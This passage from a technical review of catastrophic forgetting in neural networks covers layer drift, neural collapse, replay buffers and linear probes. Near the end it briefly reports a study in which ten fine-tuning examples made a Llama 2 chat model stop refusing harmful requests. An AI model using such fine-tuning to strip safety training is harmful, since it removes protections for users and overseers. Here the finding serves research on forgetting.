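Some of the forgetting came from the new head, which starts with random weights. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only this head for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network, all three architectures forgot less and learned the second task about as well. They suggest that forgetting is worse when the head and the layers below it adapt to each other at the same time.

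However, large weight changes near the output do not always cause forgetting. When Ramasesh and colleagues set the two tasks' features at right angles, as in the 90-degree case of the two-weight example, training on the second task changed the final layer's weights considerably but did not change the network's predictions on the first task.

### Drift over fifty tasks

Kim and colleagues followed the first task's features through a sequence of 50 tasks and developed a theory of how they change. A linear probe would measure the loss more directly, but the best probe for a deep network is hard to analyse mathematically, so they worked with representation discrepancy. They prove that, at a given layer,

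D ≤ μ c S × (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

S is the length of the longest old feature at that layer. ω is the largest displacement in the layer below, divided by the length of the longest old feature there. The constants μ and c reflect how much a signal can shrink as it passes through a layer. If nothing in the layer below has moved, ω and the bound are both zero. The bound rises with ω to a peak at about ω = 2.4, then falls slightly towards μcS.

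The proof assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weights into its earlier ones. Kim and colleagues fitted such maps in three kinds of network and found almost no error. To describe how the bound changes over time, they also assume that displacement grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Earlier theory showed only that displacement grows no faster than proportionally.

The levelling-off is less informative than it seems, because D can never exceed S in any network. Setting T to zero leaves a misfit of exactly S. Since μ and c are at least 1, the bound levels off at or above this limit. Features in later layers also tended to be longer in the networks studied, so the discrepancy there can be larger even if the relative change is the same.

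A second theorem concerns speed. In a network of width m, the rate at which the bound for layer k reaches its peak is at most

(√2 − 1) × γ m^(−β) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (λμc)ⁱ / λ

where γ and β are positive constants and λ reflects how much the weights grow during training. Each extra layer adds a term to the sum, so faster forgetting is possible in later layers. Greater width lowers the limit. This is because each layer receives features that earlier layers have already shifted, and then adds a change of its own. If nine layers each add a shift of 2% and pass on earlier shifts at full strength, the features at the top can move by 18%. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) gives this as the likely reason why first-task features still drifted in a network whose important units were frozen: earlier layers could still change the inputs to those units. But Kim and colleagues' theorem only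 sets an upper limit on the rate, so it does not prove that later layers must forget faster.

Their evidence comes from two sequences of 50 tasks, with two classes per task from CIFAR-100 and five per task from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They trained a ResNet with nine blocks of layers on each sequence and used linear probes to measure first-task accuracy at every block. At the last block, probe accuracy fell over roughly the first ten additional tasks and then stayed within a band. Discrepancy closely tracked the loss of probe accuracy, with R² values of 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on ImageNet (1 would mean all points lay on a straight line). On CIFAR-100, later blocks lost more accuracy and levelled off sooner, and wider networks took longer to level off.

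Even after the levelling off, the network retained some of what it had learned on the first task. At every block, the final network's features were much closer to the first-task network's features than an untrained network's were. The time of levelling off is approximate because it comes from the first peak of a smooth curve fitted to irregular data.

Despite their apparent conflict, the effect of width and Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that wider networks lost nearly the same percentage of their accuracy as narrower ones can both hold, because the studies used different measures. Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy at the network's own output after one further task, while Kim and colleagues measured how many tasks passed before the probe loss levelled off.

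### When CKA stays high but function is lost

*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2022) reports a case where CKA understated the damage. A semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, learned 15 kinds of object and then five more. During the second task, any objects of the first 15 kinds were labeled "background".

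Researchers measured functional change by stitching the new network to the old one. They passed an image through the new network up to layer n, fed the resulting activations into layer n+1 of the old network, and scored the output on the old classes. If the score stays high, the old network's later layers can still use the new features. For the first few layers, the score stayed high under every training method. For the later layers of the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, the stitched network kept only about 30% of the original score after naive sequential training, but about 90% with either of two methods that penalize changes to important weights.

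The decoder, which turns the features into a labelled image, showed a sharper change. With one of the penalty methods, stitching after layer 17 still gave correct labels for people and bicycles, but stitching after layer 18 labelled them as background. CKA showed only a minor change in the decoder for both penalty methods. The activations had moved only slightly, but in a way that strongly affected the layers above. When Kalb and Beyerer changed the loss so that "background" could also mean an old class, the sudden drop at layer 18 disappeared.

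Direct stitching has the opposite weakness to CKA. It would show a total loss in the rotation example, where a linear probe finds none. Stitching usually includes a trainable layer between the two networks, which could undo the rotation. Even then, success in one direction does not show that the networks are equivalent. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that their features hold the same information about a task only if stitching works in both directions.

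The 2023 survey describes a benchmark that tested how well more than 20 similarity measures matched differences in the networks' behaviour. None was consistently the best, so no single score replaces CKA for every purpose. Tests of function, such as stitching, resetting layers or linear probes, provide the most useful evidence about forgetting. Like CKA, all three indicate that the early layers of most image networks retain what the old task needs.

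### Networks in which early layers matter

Kalb and Beyerer also found an exception in UNet, a segmentation network with direct connections from early layers to late ones. Drift began much earlier in UNet than in their other networks, and they think these connections are the likely reason.

Results from language models vary more. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), earlier research found that fine-tuning BERT, a text model from 2018, mainly changed its top layers. The amount of change depends on the new task. In *SliceFine* (2025), training a model to recognize paraphrases left even its final layer close to the original, while training it to judge sentiment or grammar changed the upper layers more. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports substantial drift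 in the middle layers of large language models, with average CKA scores between 0.41 and 0.61.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The main direction of the features changed first in the bottom layers, and the changes then spread upwards. Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best other method they tried without stored data reached 22%.

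A small change near the input passes through every later layer and can grow, so the layers that drift most are not always the ones where the harmful change begins. Researchers can find where it began by resetting or freezing layers, but not by comparing the layers' CKA scores.

### Does drift give early warning?

If features move before accuracy falls, drift could give early warning of forgetting. Kazanskii (2026), in *Geometry of Forgetting*, tested this with representation flux, which measures how far an example's features move between one pass through the training data and the next. The networks were trained in a class-incremental setting and replayed a small store of old examples.

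On split MNIST, average flux peaked at each change of task, and the rate at which correct answers became wrong peaked one pass later. The order was less clear on the other three benchmarks, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Kazanskii also measured how well flux separated forgotten examples from retained ones, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten example ranks above a randomly chosen retained one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

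| Benchmark | Flux alone | All geometric measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 0.733 | 0.783 |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 0.700 | 0.740 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.796 |
| Split TinyImageNet | 0.514 | 0.629 |

Flux was moderately informative on three benchmarks and useless by itself on the hardest. These scores compare movement and forgetting over the same interval, so they show that the two are associated, which a change of task could explain, but not that flux predicts forgetting. Computing flux also requires the old inputs, and anyone who has kept those with their labels can test accuracy directly.

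An intervention gives better evidence that drift causes some forgetting. Kazanskii added a penalty that kept the features of replayed examples close to their stored values. With the best penalty strength, mean forgetting fell from 32.7 to 24.0 points on split MNIST and from 27.8 to 19.3 on split CIFAR-10, although the gain in final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within noise. On split MNIST, the penalty helped when applied to the last hidden layer but made almost no difference when applied to the first, which again suggests that drift matters more in the layers nearest the output. However, the penalty also gives the network extra training on the stored examples, so reduced drift may not explain all of the benefit.

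Features can also stay still while the network forgets. Kazanskii proves that an example can go from right to wrong only if

L × Φ + Δ ≥ m

where m is the original margin by which the right class leads, Φ is the flux, L limits how much the margin can change per unit of movement, and Δ is the change in the margin due to the head alone. In the two-weight example, the features are the inputs themselves, so Φ is always zero and all the forgetting comes from the head.

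Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested signals that come before most of the damage. He trained small networks on pairs of tasks, recorded each signal during roughly the first 5% of training on the second task, and compared it with the eventual rise in loss on the first. One of the signals, the Lie bracket, measures how much the order of training matters:

H_B g_A − H_A g_B

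g_A and g_B are the gradients of the old and new losses, and H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the weights move. Taking a small step on the old task and then one on the new can produce different weights than taking the same steps in reverse order. The bracket multiplied by η² approximates this difference. In the two-weight example, after training on a, g_A is zero and g_B is 0.6b, so the bracket is −0.36a. Its length, 0.36, equals the amount by which the prediction for a will fall.

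This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Kwapong stored a short summary of the old gradient and its main directions of change, discarded the old data, and estimated the bracket from the summary. The table shows rank correlations with eventual forgetting, where 1 means that ranking the runs by the signal gives exactly the right order.

| Early signal | Slow forgetting (MNIST / Fashion-MNIST / CIFAR-10) | Fast forgetting (same order) |
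|---|---|---|
| Bracket from stored summary | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.40 / 0.78 / 0.46 |
| Movement of important weights | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.59 / 0.79 / 0.84 |
| Loss on the old data | 0.81 / 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.84 |

Forgetting was slow in the task-incremental setting, where accuracy fell by about one point on average, and fast in the domain-incremental setting, where average drops ranged from 19 to 35 points. In the slow case, the loss on old data had barely changed by the early reading, which probably explains why the bracket could match or beat direct testing. In the fast case, the weights soon moved too far for the stored summary to stay accurate, and testing on old data was the best signal or tied for best.

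The bracket also failed to predict slow forgetting in a small network that averaged only 78% accuracy on each task learned alone; the correlation was −0.12. The network had not finished learning the old task, so the gradient of the old loss was still large, and much of the damage came from that slope rather than from the loss's curvature.

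## Where do old examples go in feature space?

Scores such as CKA measure how much the features of old examples have changed, but not where they have moved. When a classifier trains on a new task for long enough, the features of the new examples form a regular arrangement, which largely determines where the features of the old examples end up.

### Neural collapse

A classifier often labels every training example correctly long before training ends, but its loss can still fall if the correct class's score moves further ahead of the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late stage, which they call the terminal phase, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and saw the same four changes, which they named neural collapse.

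The features of each class gather at their mean until almost no spread remains within the class, while the class means move apart. Subtracting the average of all the class means from each one gives centred means, which approach equal lengths and equal angles between every pair. For C classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal spacing possible. Two centred means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. The head's weights for each class also come to point along that class's centred mean, so the head ends up assigning each example to the class whose mean is nearest to the example's features.

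Neural collapse is different from model collapse, a failure of generative models that train on their own output (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026). Neural collapse describes only training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test images did not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. This difference between training examples and other examples of the same class becomes important with replay.

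### The active subspace

The centred means of K classes add up to zero, so they span only K − 1 dimensions. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2026), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call this span the active subspace. A task with ten classes has an active subspace of 9 dimensions. A ResNet-18 typically represents an image with 512 numbers, so such a task leaves 503 dimensions unused.

After collapse, the head's weights lie entirely within the active subspace, so moving a feature vector in the other 503 dimensions does not change the network's outputs or the loss. Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that further training on the task moves features only within the active subspace, which therefore stays fixed. The part of each feature vector outside the subspace does not change unless training includes weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each step and shrinks that part too.

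This conclusion is approximate. Moving features outside the active subspace does not reduce the loss, but the same backbone weights produce the feature components inside and outside that subspace, so a step that adjusts one component can also disturb the other.

### Old classes without replay

Suppose a network has learned ten classes and now trains on ten new ones, with no stored examples of the old ones. The new classes form their own active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues tracked the projection of the old classes' centred means onto this subspace during training and found that it disappears soon after the switch.

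Images from classes a network has never seen behave in much the same way. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, in a collapsed network whose head has no bias terms, a class's average projection onto the active subspace is zero exactly when the head gives it the same average score for every option. In this sense, the network treats an old class as an unfamiliar one. But individual old images still scatter within the active subspace, so the head may label one handwritten zero "two" and another "three".

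Whatever still distinguishes the average features of the old classes now lies outside the active subspace. Each training step multiplies it by

1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995, and the remaining features halve in length after about 13,900 steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues' standard CIFAR-100 runs used a weaker decay of 0.0001 and about 15,600 steps per task. At that rate, halving takes about 69,000 steps, and about 86% of the length would survive the next task.

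These times are rough estimates because the derivation treats the features as proportional to the weights. In a plain network of L layers without biases or normalization, shrinking every weight to a fraction c of its size shrinks the features to c^L of theirs, so old features could disappear much sooner.

To estimate whether a linear classifier could still separate two old classes, Lanzillotta and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio:

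SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (V₁ + V₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the classes' mean features, and V₁ and V₂ are the total variances around those means. The ratio is a lower bound on a standard measure of separation, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of the directions in which the features vary. Without replay, and leaving out constants, the ratio after n steps in the collapsed state scales as

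SNR ~ s / (s + β), where s = (1 − ηλ)²ⁿ

and β is the squared length of the current classes' centred means. The s in the numerator comes from the distance between the old means, which lies outside the active subspace. The denominator combines the old examples' spread outside the subspace, which shrinks at the same rate, with their spread inside it, which grows with β. If β and all the constants are 1, the SNR starts at 0.5. With the first set of values above, it falls to 0.2 after 13,900 steps and to 0.06 after 27,700.

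Weight decay thus shrinks s, which wipes out the old signal, but it also keeps β small, which reduces the noise. Without weight decay, the SNR never falls to zero if β stays constant. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, the net effect of weight decay differed between the three settings. In the task- and class-incremental settings, β grew from task to task because the head weights for new classes started much smaller than the existing ones. Starting them at a matching size stopped the growth but barely changed forgetting, so the growth probably contributed little to forgetting in those runs.

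The theory predicts that the features of old examples are lost most completely in class-incremental learning, where the head also learns that no current example belongs to an old class. These features should eventually shrink to zero.

### Small buffers preserve features better than predictions

A replay buffer mixes a few old examples into later training, which gives the old classes a place in the active subspace again. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the old examples as a mixture. A share π of the old class behaves like the collapsed classes in training, and the rest behaves like an unseen class. They assume that π rises smoothly with the size of the buffer. In the long run, the SNR then approaches a value proportional to

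(π / (1 − π))²

Any buffer that makes π greater than zero therefore keeps the old classes separable to some degree, but the guarantee can be weak. The expression falls from 1 when π is 0.5 to about 0.012 when π is 0.1.

Lanzillotta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Shallow forgetting is the loss of accuracy at the network's own output, and deep forgetting is the loss that remains even when a linear probe is trained on the network's features. They measured both on three image collections, each split into ten tasks: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the first two and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CUB-200. They also fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them, on CIFAR-100. The buffers ranged from no stored images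 to nearly all of the old data.

A small buffer prevented most of the deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting required a much larger one. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this difference the replay efficiency gap.

Another experiment used a narrower network, whose last layer before the head had only 10 dimensions. It learned CIFAR-100 as four tasks of 25 classes each, with a buffer of 5% of the old data, or 25 images per class. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

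| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |

The gap was widest in the class-incremental setting, where a probe would have avoided half the loss. But deep forgetting was substantial in all three settings, so a small buffer does not always protect the features.

### Why the head needs more examples

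The probe has an advantage over the head in these comparisons because Lanzillotta and colleagues trained the probe on labelled features from the full dataset, while the head learned the old classes from the stored examples alone. Neural collapse adds to the head's disadvantage, because the stored examples collapse during training while the other old examples remain spread out.

Suppose the stored examples of two old classes have collapsed to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the head classifies an example by the sign of w · z, where z is its feature vector. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) give the stored examples identical scores, and both classify them correctly. Now take an example of the first class that was not in the buffer, at (1, −1). The weights (1, 0) give it a score of 1, which is right, but (1, 3) give it 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong. The stored examples contain no information about the second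 weight, so replay leaves it wherever earlier training or the current task put it. A probe trained on all the old examples would have a better boundary because those examples also vary in the second coordinate.

The same kind of ambiguity caused forgetting in the two-weight example. Here the buffer contains old examples, but their features have become so alike that they constrain the head in very few directions. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that this collapse was stronger with smaller buffers.

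On average, the stored examples also lay further from the overall mean than their class as a whole did, so the head learned class centres that were too far out.

To separate the two errors, Lanzillotta and colleagues built linear classifiers on TinyImageNet from the class means and covariance, which describes how the features spread in each direction. Ignoring the covariance reduced accuracy sharply, and replacing the true means with the buffer's means reduced it further. When both statistics were estimated from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. Both estimates differed from the true values until the buffer contained nearly all of the old data.

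The theoretical guarantee applies only to the separability of features, so it doesn't rule out harm to the network's predictions. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows that replaying old examples can make forgetting worse in a linear model, where the features cannot move.

### What the theory assumes

Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory describes networks trained to convergence on every task. They trained the ResNet-18 for 200 passes through the first task's data and for about as many steps on each later task. The theory leaves out the period just after a task switch, when forgetting probably begins. That period can matter a lot. For example, the language model that Zheng and colleagues trained on invented biographies lost most of its old answers within 150 steps.

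The result for replay also requires each batch to contain equal numbers of examples from every task. If the old classes are too rare, the head can give nearly identical outputs for all of them, an effect called minority collapse. The mixture model is exact only with no buffer or a complete one. For sizes in between, it is a hypothesis that Lanzillotta and colleagues tested by experiment.

Standard neural collapse needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions for K classes. Language models usually don't meet this condition because their vocabularies are much larger than their feature dimension. In the 10-dimensional network, features still gathered at their class means and the head still aligned with those means, but the angles between means were much less equal. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting remained, so it does not depend on equal angles.

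The theory also assumes that training uses class labels. In *On the Geometry of Forgetting in Continual Self-Supervised Learning*, Chakravarthy trained networks on CIFAR-100 without labels, in five tasks of 20 classes, by teaching them to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. The subspace containing most of the variation in the first task's features turned substantially during later tasks, as measured by the angles between its earlier and later positions, although a subspace can turn without any loss of information. A small replay buffer slowed the turning only weakly and raised probe accuracy by about two or three points. Without labels, replay has no class means to hold in place, which may explain the small benefit.

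### Faded and misread patterns

A class mean combines many visual patterns, such as fur, wheels or grass. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip and colleagues track each pattern separately. They assume that each pattern has a direction in a layer's activation space, and that the layer's activations are a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its pattern is present. Interpretability researchers often call each pattern a feature, but elsewhere "features" means an input's whole vector of activations.

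Let uᵢ be the vector for pattern i. Its length and its overlap with the other vectors determine its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (uᵢ · uᵢ)² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ)²

The sum includes pattern i itself. A vector's capacity is 1 if it is at right angles to all the others, and lower if it overlaps with any of them. Two vectors of length 1 with an overlap of 0.6, like the inputs in the two-weight example, each have a capacity of 0.74. If the first shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the second's rises to 0.92. If the vectors were at right angles, halving the first would leave both capacities at 1.

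Later training can therefore damage a pattern in two ways. It can reduce the pattern's capacity by shrinking its vector or turning it towards the vectors of other patterns. It can also turn or rescale the vector while the layers above keep weights suited to the old one. New readout weights can correct this misreading if the pattern has kept its capacity. A loss of capacity is harder to repair because other patterns then interfere with any linear readout.

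Masip and colleagues analysed these changes in a toy model that predicts a number by reading a weighted sum of patterns. If w is the readout for the new task, one training step changes a pattern's vector on average by

Δuᵢ = −η × average(e × fᵢ) × w

where e is the prediction error on a new example and fᵢ is the strength of pattern i in that example. The best case is a new task in which the old patterns never appear. Then fᵢ is always zero and their vectors do not move, although weight decay would still shrink them. In the worst case according to the theory, the old patterns appear throughout the new data but point to opposite answers.

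They tested the model on five tasks, with 80 patterns sharing 20 dimensions. When tasks had no patterns in common, forgetting was close to zero. When all patterns appeared in every task, forgetting depended on how the tasks used them:

- If the tasks used the patterns in the same way, the network lost 21% of its old score, but a linear probe lost almost nothing, because the vectors had only grown.
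- If the tasks used them in opposite ways, the network lost 33% and the probe 16%.
- If the old patterns were irrelevant to the new task, the network lost 36%.

The greatest loss thus came from patterns that were present but useless, because training on the new task did nothing to preserve them. The case of opposite uses also shows a limit of the capacity measure. The vectors grew and their capacity rose, but the probe lost accuracy because the new task had rearranged the vectors so that different patterns interfered with one another.

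Adding layers made forgetting worse, even though the extra layers were linear and could not represent anything new. When tasks shared patterns, capacity fell drastically. Some forgetting occurred even when the tasks had no patterns in common, because the vectors grew and the old readouts gave wrong outputs for them. In a deeper network, several layers of weights jointly produce each vector, so training on a new task can change an old pattern's vector even if the new task doesn't use that pattern. This happened in the two-weight example with an added layer.

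### Tracing patterns in a Vision Transformer

In a real network, the patterns are unknown, and researchers have to infer them from activations. Masip and colleagues did this with a crosscoder, a second network that finds a common set of patterns in several versions of the first. They trained a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, with a separate head for each task, and saved a copy after every task. The crosscoder represented all five copies' activations for the same image with 192 units, of which only six could be active at once. It then reconstructed each copy's activations from these units, using separate output weights for each copy. Each unit stands for one pattern, and its output weights for a given copy estimate that pattern's vector at that stage of training. Comparing these weights across copies shows whether the vector has turned, grown or shrunk.

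For each task, Masip and colleagues followed the five patterns that were most predictive and that the head relied on most. In the layer just before the head, these patterns' vectors generally grew while the network learned their task and shrank during later tasks, but their overlap with other vectors hardly changed. They then built new heads from the current vectors, weighting each pattern by its original importance. If misreading were the main problem, these heads should have restored the old accuracy, but they did so only for the first task and barely helped with the others. This suggests that most of the loss came from fading.

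This evidence is preliminary. The crosscoder's patterns are approximations, and the new heads relied on only a few of them, so a linear probe trained on the full features might have recovered more. The result also depended on the setting, since the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more when the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far. In the earlier layers, the patterns gained length and capacity as training continued, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that the early layers of their networks hardly changed.

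Some of the patterns that mattered most for the first task, which was to tell dogs from trucks, also responded to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. These backgrounds also appeared in later tasks but no longer predicted the same labels, much as in the toy model's worst cases.

### Comparing the two accounts

In both accounts, old knowledge can survive in the features while the head fails to use it, and old features can shrink. But the accounts differ on why they shrink. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, the part of the old features outside the active subspace shrinks only through weight decay. The Vision Transformer had no weight decay, so its fading patterns must have another cause. Old classes may have lost their projection onto the new active subspace, which is the earlier step in the theory, or the network may never have reached the collapsed state that the theory requires.

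A linear probe could help distinguish a loss of projection from a wider loss of information. If old patterns fade only in the directions that the new task uses, the remaining directions should still separate the old classes, and should keep doing so if there is no weight decay. If the new task's gradients also weaken the patterns in those remaining directions, probe accuracy should fall.

Lanzillotta and colleagues' account makes more specific predictions for a network trained to convergence with labels, including how fast the old features shrink, and it explains why the head needs a large buffer. Masip and colleagues' account covers earlier layers and shorter training, but it doesn't predict how much a real network will forget, and applying it requires a reliable way to identify the patterns.

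## Is the old knowledge erased or only out of reach?

A network that no longer answers correctly on old data may have lost what it knew, or it may still hold the knowledge in a form its output doesn't use. A new head or brief retraining might recover knowledge that is out of reach, but the network would have to relearn erased knowledge. Researchers have defended both views with the same tool, the linear probe. Much of their disagreement arises because they compare the probe's score with different baselines.

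### What probes recover

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) argues that naive sequential training leaves most of the old knowledge in the features. The paper repeats the experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues taught a network five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. In the ResNet, first-task accuracy at the network's own output fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probes on the first two blocks were about one percentage point more accurate after the second task than before it. Yet CKA at the last block was only 0.22, which on its own would suggest that little of the old representation had survived.

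The difference was larger over ten CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each. Output accuracy on the first task dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe at the end still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times wider raised the final probe accuracy to 70.5% but barely changed the final output accuracy (21.2%). In a sequence of 20 tasks, first-task probe accuracy stayed fairly flat in the later stages, and the pattern was similar over 200 tasks.

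Probes also made Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains a network to reproduce its earlier outputs, look less useful. After a network trained on ImageNet had learned to classify birds, its ImageNet accuracy was 50.9% with naive training and 63.6% with Learning without Forgetting. With probes, which gave both networks a fresh head, the scores were 64.5% and 67.2%, so the method's advantage fell from 12.7 percentage points to 2.7.

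A few labelled examples can be enough to use the surviving features. Davari and colleagues trained another network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of images that share a label. After the last task, they averaged the features of five old images per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, compared with 52.1% when they replayed five images per class throughout training. In all these tests the network was told which task each image came from, so the results don't cover the harder class-incremental setting.

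### How much had the task added?

A probe score of 64.8% sounds like good memory, but a probe might have scored nearly as well before the network ever trained on the task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore divide the loss by what the task had added. With a(k, j) again standing for accuracy on task j after training on task k, the relative forgetting of task j is

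[a(j, j) − a(k, j)] / [a(j, j) − a(j − 1, j)]

The top is the standard forgetting score, and the bottom is the improvement made while training on task j. A value of 0 means that the network kept the whole improvement, and 1 means that it lost all of it. The accuracies can come from the output or from a probe. In an invented task with five classes, they might be:

| Measured at | Before the task | Just after | Later | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
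|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20% | 80% | 25% | 55 | 92% |
| Probe | 60% | 82% | 63% | 19 | 86% |

The output starts at chance because the head for this task is untrained. The probe starts at 60% because earlier tasks have already produced useful features. The probe loses far fewer points than the output, but nearly the same share of the accuracy it gained from training on the task.

Real networks behaved much like this. Hess and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. For most tasks, relative forgetting approached 1 at both the output and the features, but probe scores for the first few tasks stopped falling after the network had trained on one or two more.

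This exception explains much of the disagreement, because Davari and colleagues' main results concern the first task. On its first task, a network learns to detect edges, textures and other patterns that help with almost any photograph. It keeps learning these patterns on later tasks, so a probe's accuracy on the first task can stay high even if the network retains nothing specific to that task.

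### A network that never saw the task

To test this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained a control network on the same sequence with one task left out. The control never trained on that task, so any probe accuracy it achieves on it comes from the other tasks. They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks.

Immediately after training on a task, the main network's probe accuracy was 12 to 23 points above the control's. By the end of the sequence, the lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small to establish that any difference remained. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. Hetherington and Seidenberg used the same logic in 1989 when they compared the previously learned ones with the unfamiliar threes.

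The control shows that the surviving features were not specific to the old task. The network may have kept them or lost and relearned them, and the control can't distinguish the two because both would produce the same score.

The lost features would also have been useful for new tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task, joined the features from all the copies, and trained a probe on a task that none of the copies had seen. The joined features beat an untrained network's features by 36.5 points, compared with 24.9 points for the final network's features alone. Most of the joined features' advantage remained after the researchers compressed them to the number of dimensions in a single copy's features.

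### What a probe can and cannot prove

A probe trained on old data shows that the current features can separate the old classes. Because the probe is given the old labels, it doesn't show that the network has retained the mapping from those features to the correct answers.

In the two-weight example, training on b took the weights from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). Starting from (1.24, 0.32) would have led to the same final weights. The old prediction for a was 1 in the first case and 1.24 in the second, so it can't be recovered from the final weights alone and is erased in the strictest sense. A linear probe still gets a perfect score, because the features are the inputs themselves and the experimenter supplies the answer for a again.

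Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, draw a stronger conclusion from their probes, that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and its accuracy on the first fell from 54.8% to zero. When they froze the backbone and trained a new head on the first task's data, accuracy returned to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original. But training a new head on a frozen backbone is itself a linear probe, and they had no control network that had never seen the task. Part of any such score must come from what the probe learns from the labels. A probe on the first block of layers even reached 66.9%, more than the whole network had achieved when it first learned the task.

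In a follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026), Trivedi and Melwani report that about eight directions in feature space were enough to preserve 90% of a probe's performance throughout training. They take this as evidence that forgotten knowledge stays compact and readable. However, the output of a linear head that classifies inputs into ten classes depends on at most nine directions, so needing only eight is not surprising. Trivedi and Melwani also found a correlation of −0.862 between how far the features had turned and how much a probe could recover. A pure rotation, like the one in the earlier example, would not have reduced the probe's performance, so this correlation suggests that some information was lost as the features moved.

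Chaudhury (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Erasure*, avoids training a new classifier. He stitched the early layers of a network that had learned a second task to the later layers and head of a copy saved before that task. Between them he placed a transport key, a small correction that converts the new activations into the form the old layers expect. He estimated the key by passing a small set of old images through both networks and comparing their activations. On CIFAR-100 split into two tasks of 50 classes, first-task accuracy had fallen from 75.0% to 39.2%. The stitched network's accuracy depended on where the old layers took over:

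| Old layers take over after | No key | With key | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 39.0% | 72.1% | 92% |
| Stage 2 | 37.4% | 64.7% | 71% |
| Stage 3 | 28.5% | 46.4% | 20% |
| Stage 4 | 39.2% | 38.6% | None |

Chaudhury reports 50% recovery at stage 3, but his accuracies work out to 20%. The 92% recovery at stage 1 shows that the first stage still passed on nearly everything the old layers needed. But the stitched version restored most of the old network, so this result doesn't show that the updated network as a whole had kept the task. The key recovered nothing when only the old head was restored. Anyone who has saved the old layers could also save the whole old network and run that, so the method is useful mainly for diagnosis.

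The best evidence that old knowledge survives comes from facts that a model cannot learn from other examples. Zheng and colleagues took the language model whose accuracy on questions about invented people had dropped to about 10%, retrained it for one pass on the questions about half of those people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to about 96%, even when they retrained the model from the end of training on the new task. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model must still have stored the facts about the people in the test half.

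They call such a loss spurious forgetting, and attribute it to a decline in task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question. They also report a safety-training case in which ten examples that taught a Llama 2 chat model to be absolutely obedient reduced its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored the rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because refusing is a general behaviour that ten examples might partly teach again.

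### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

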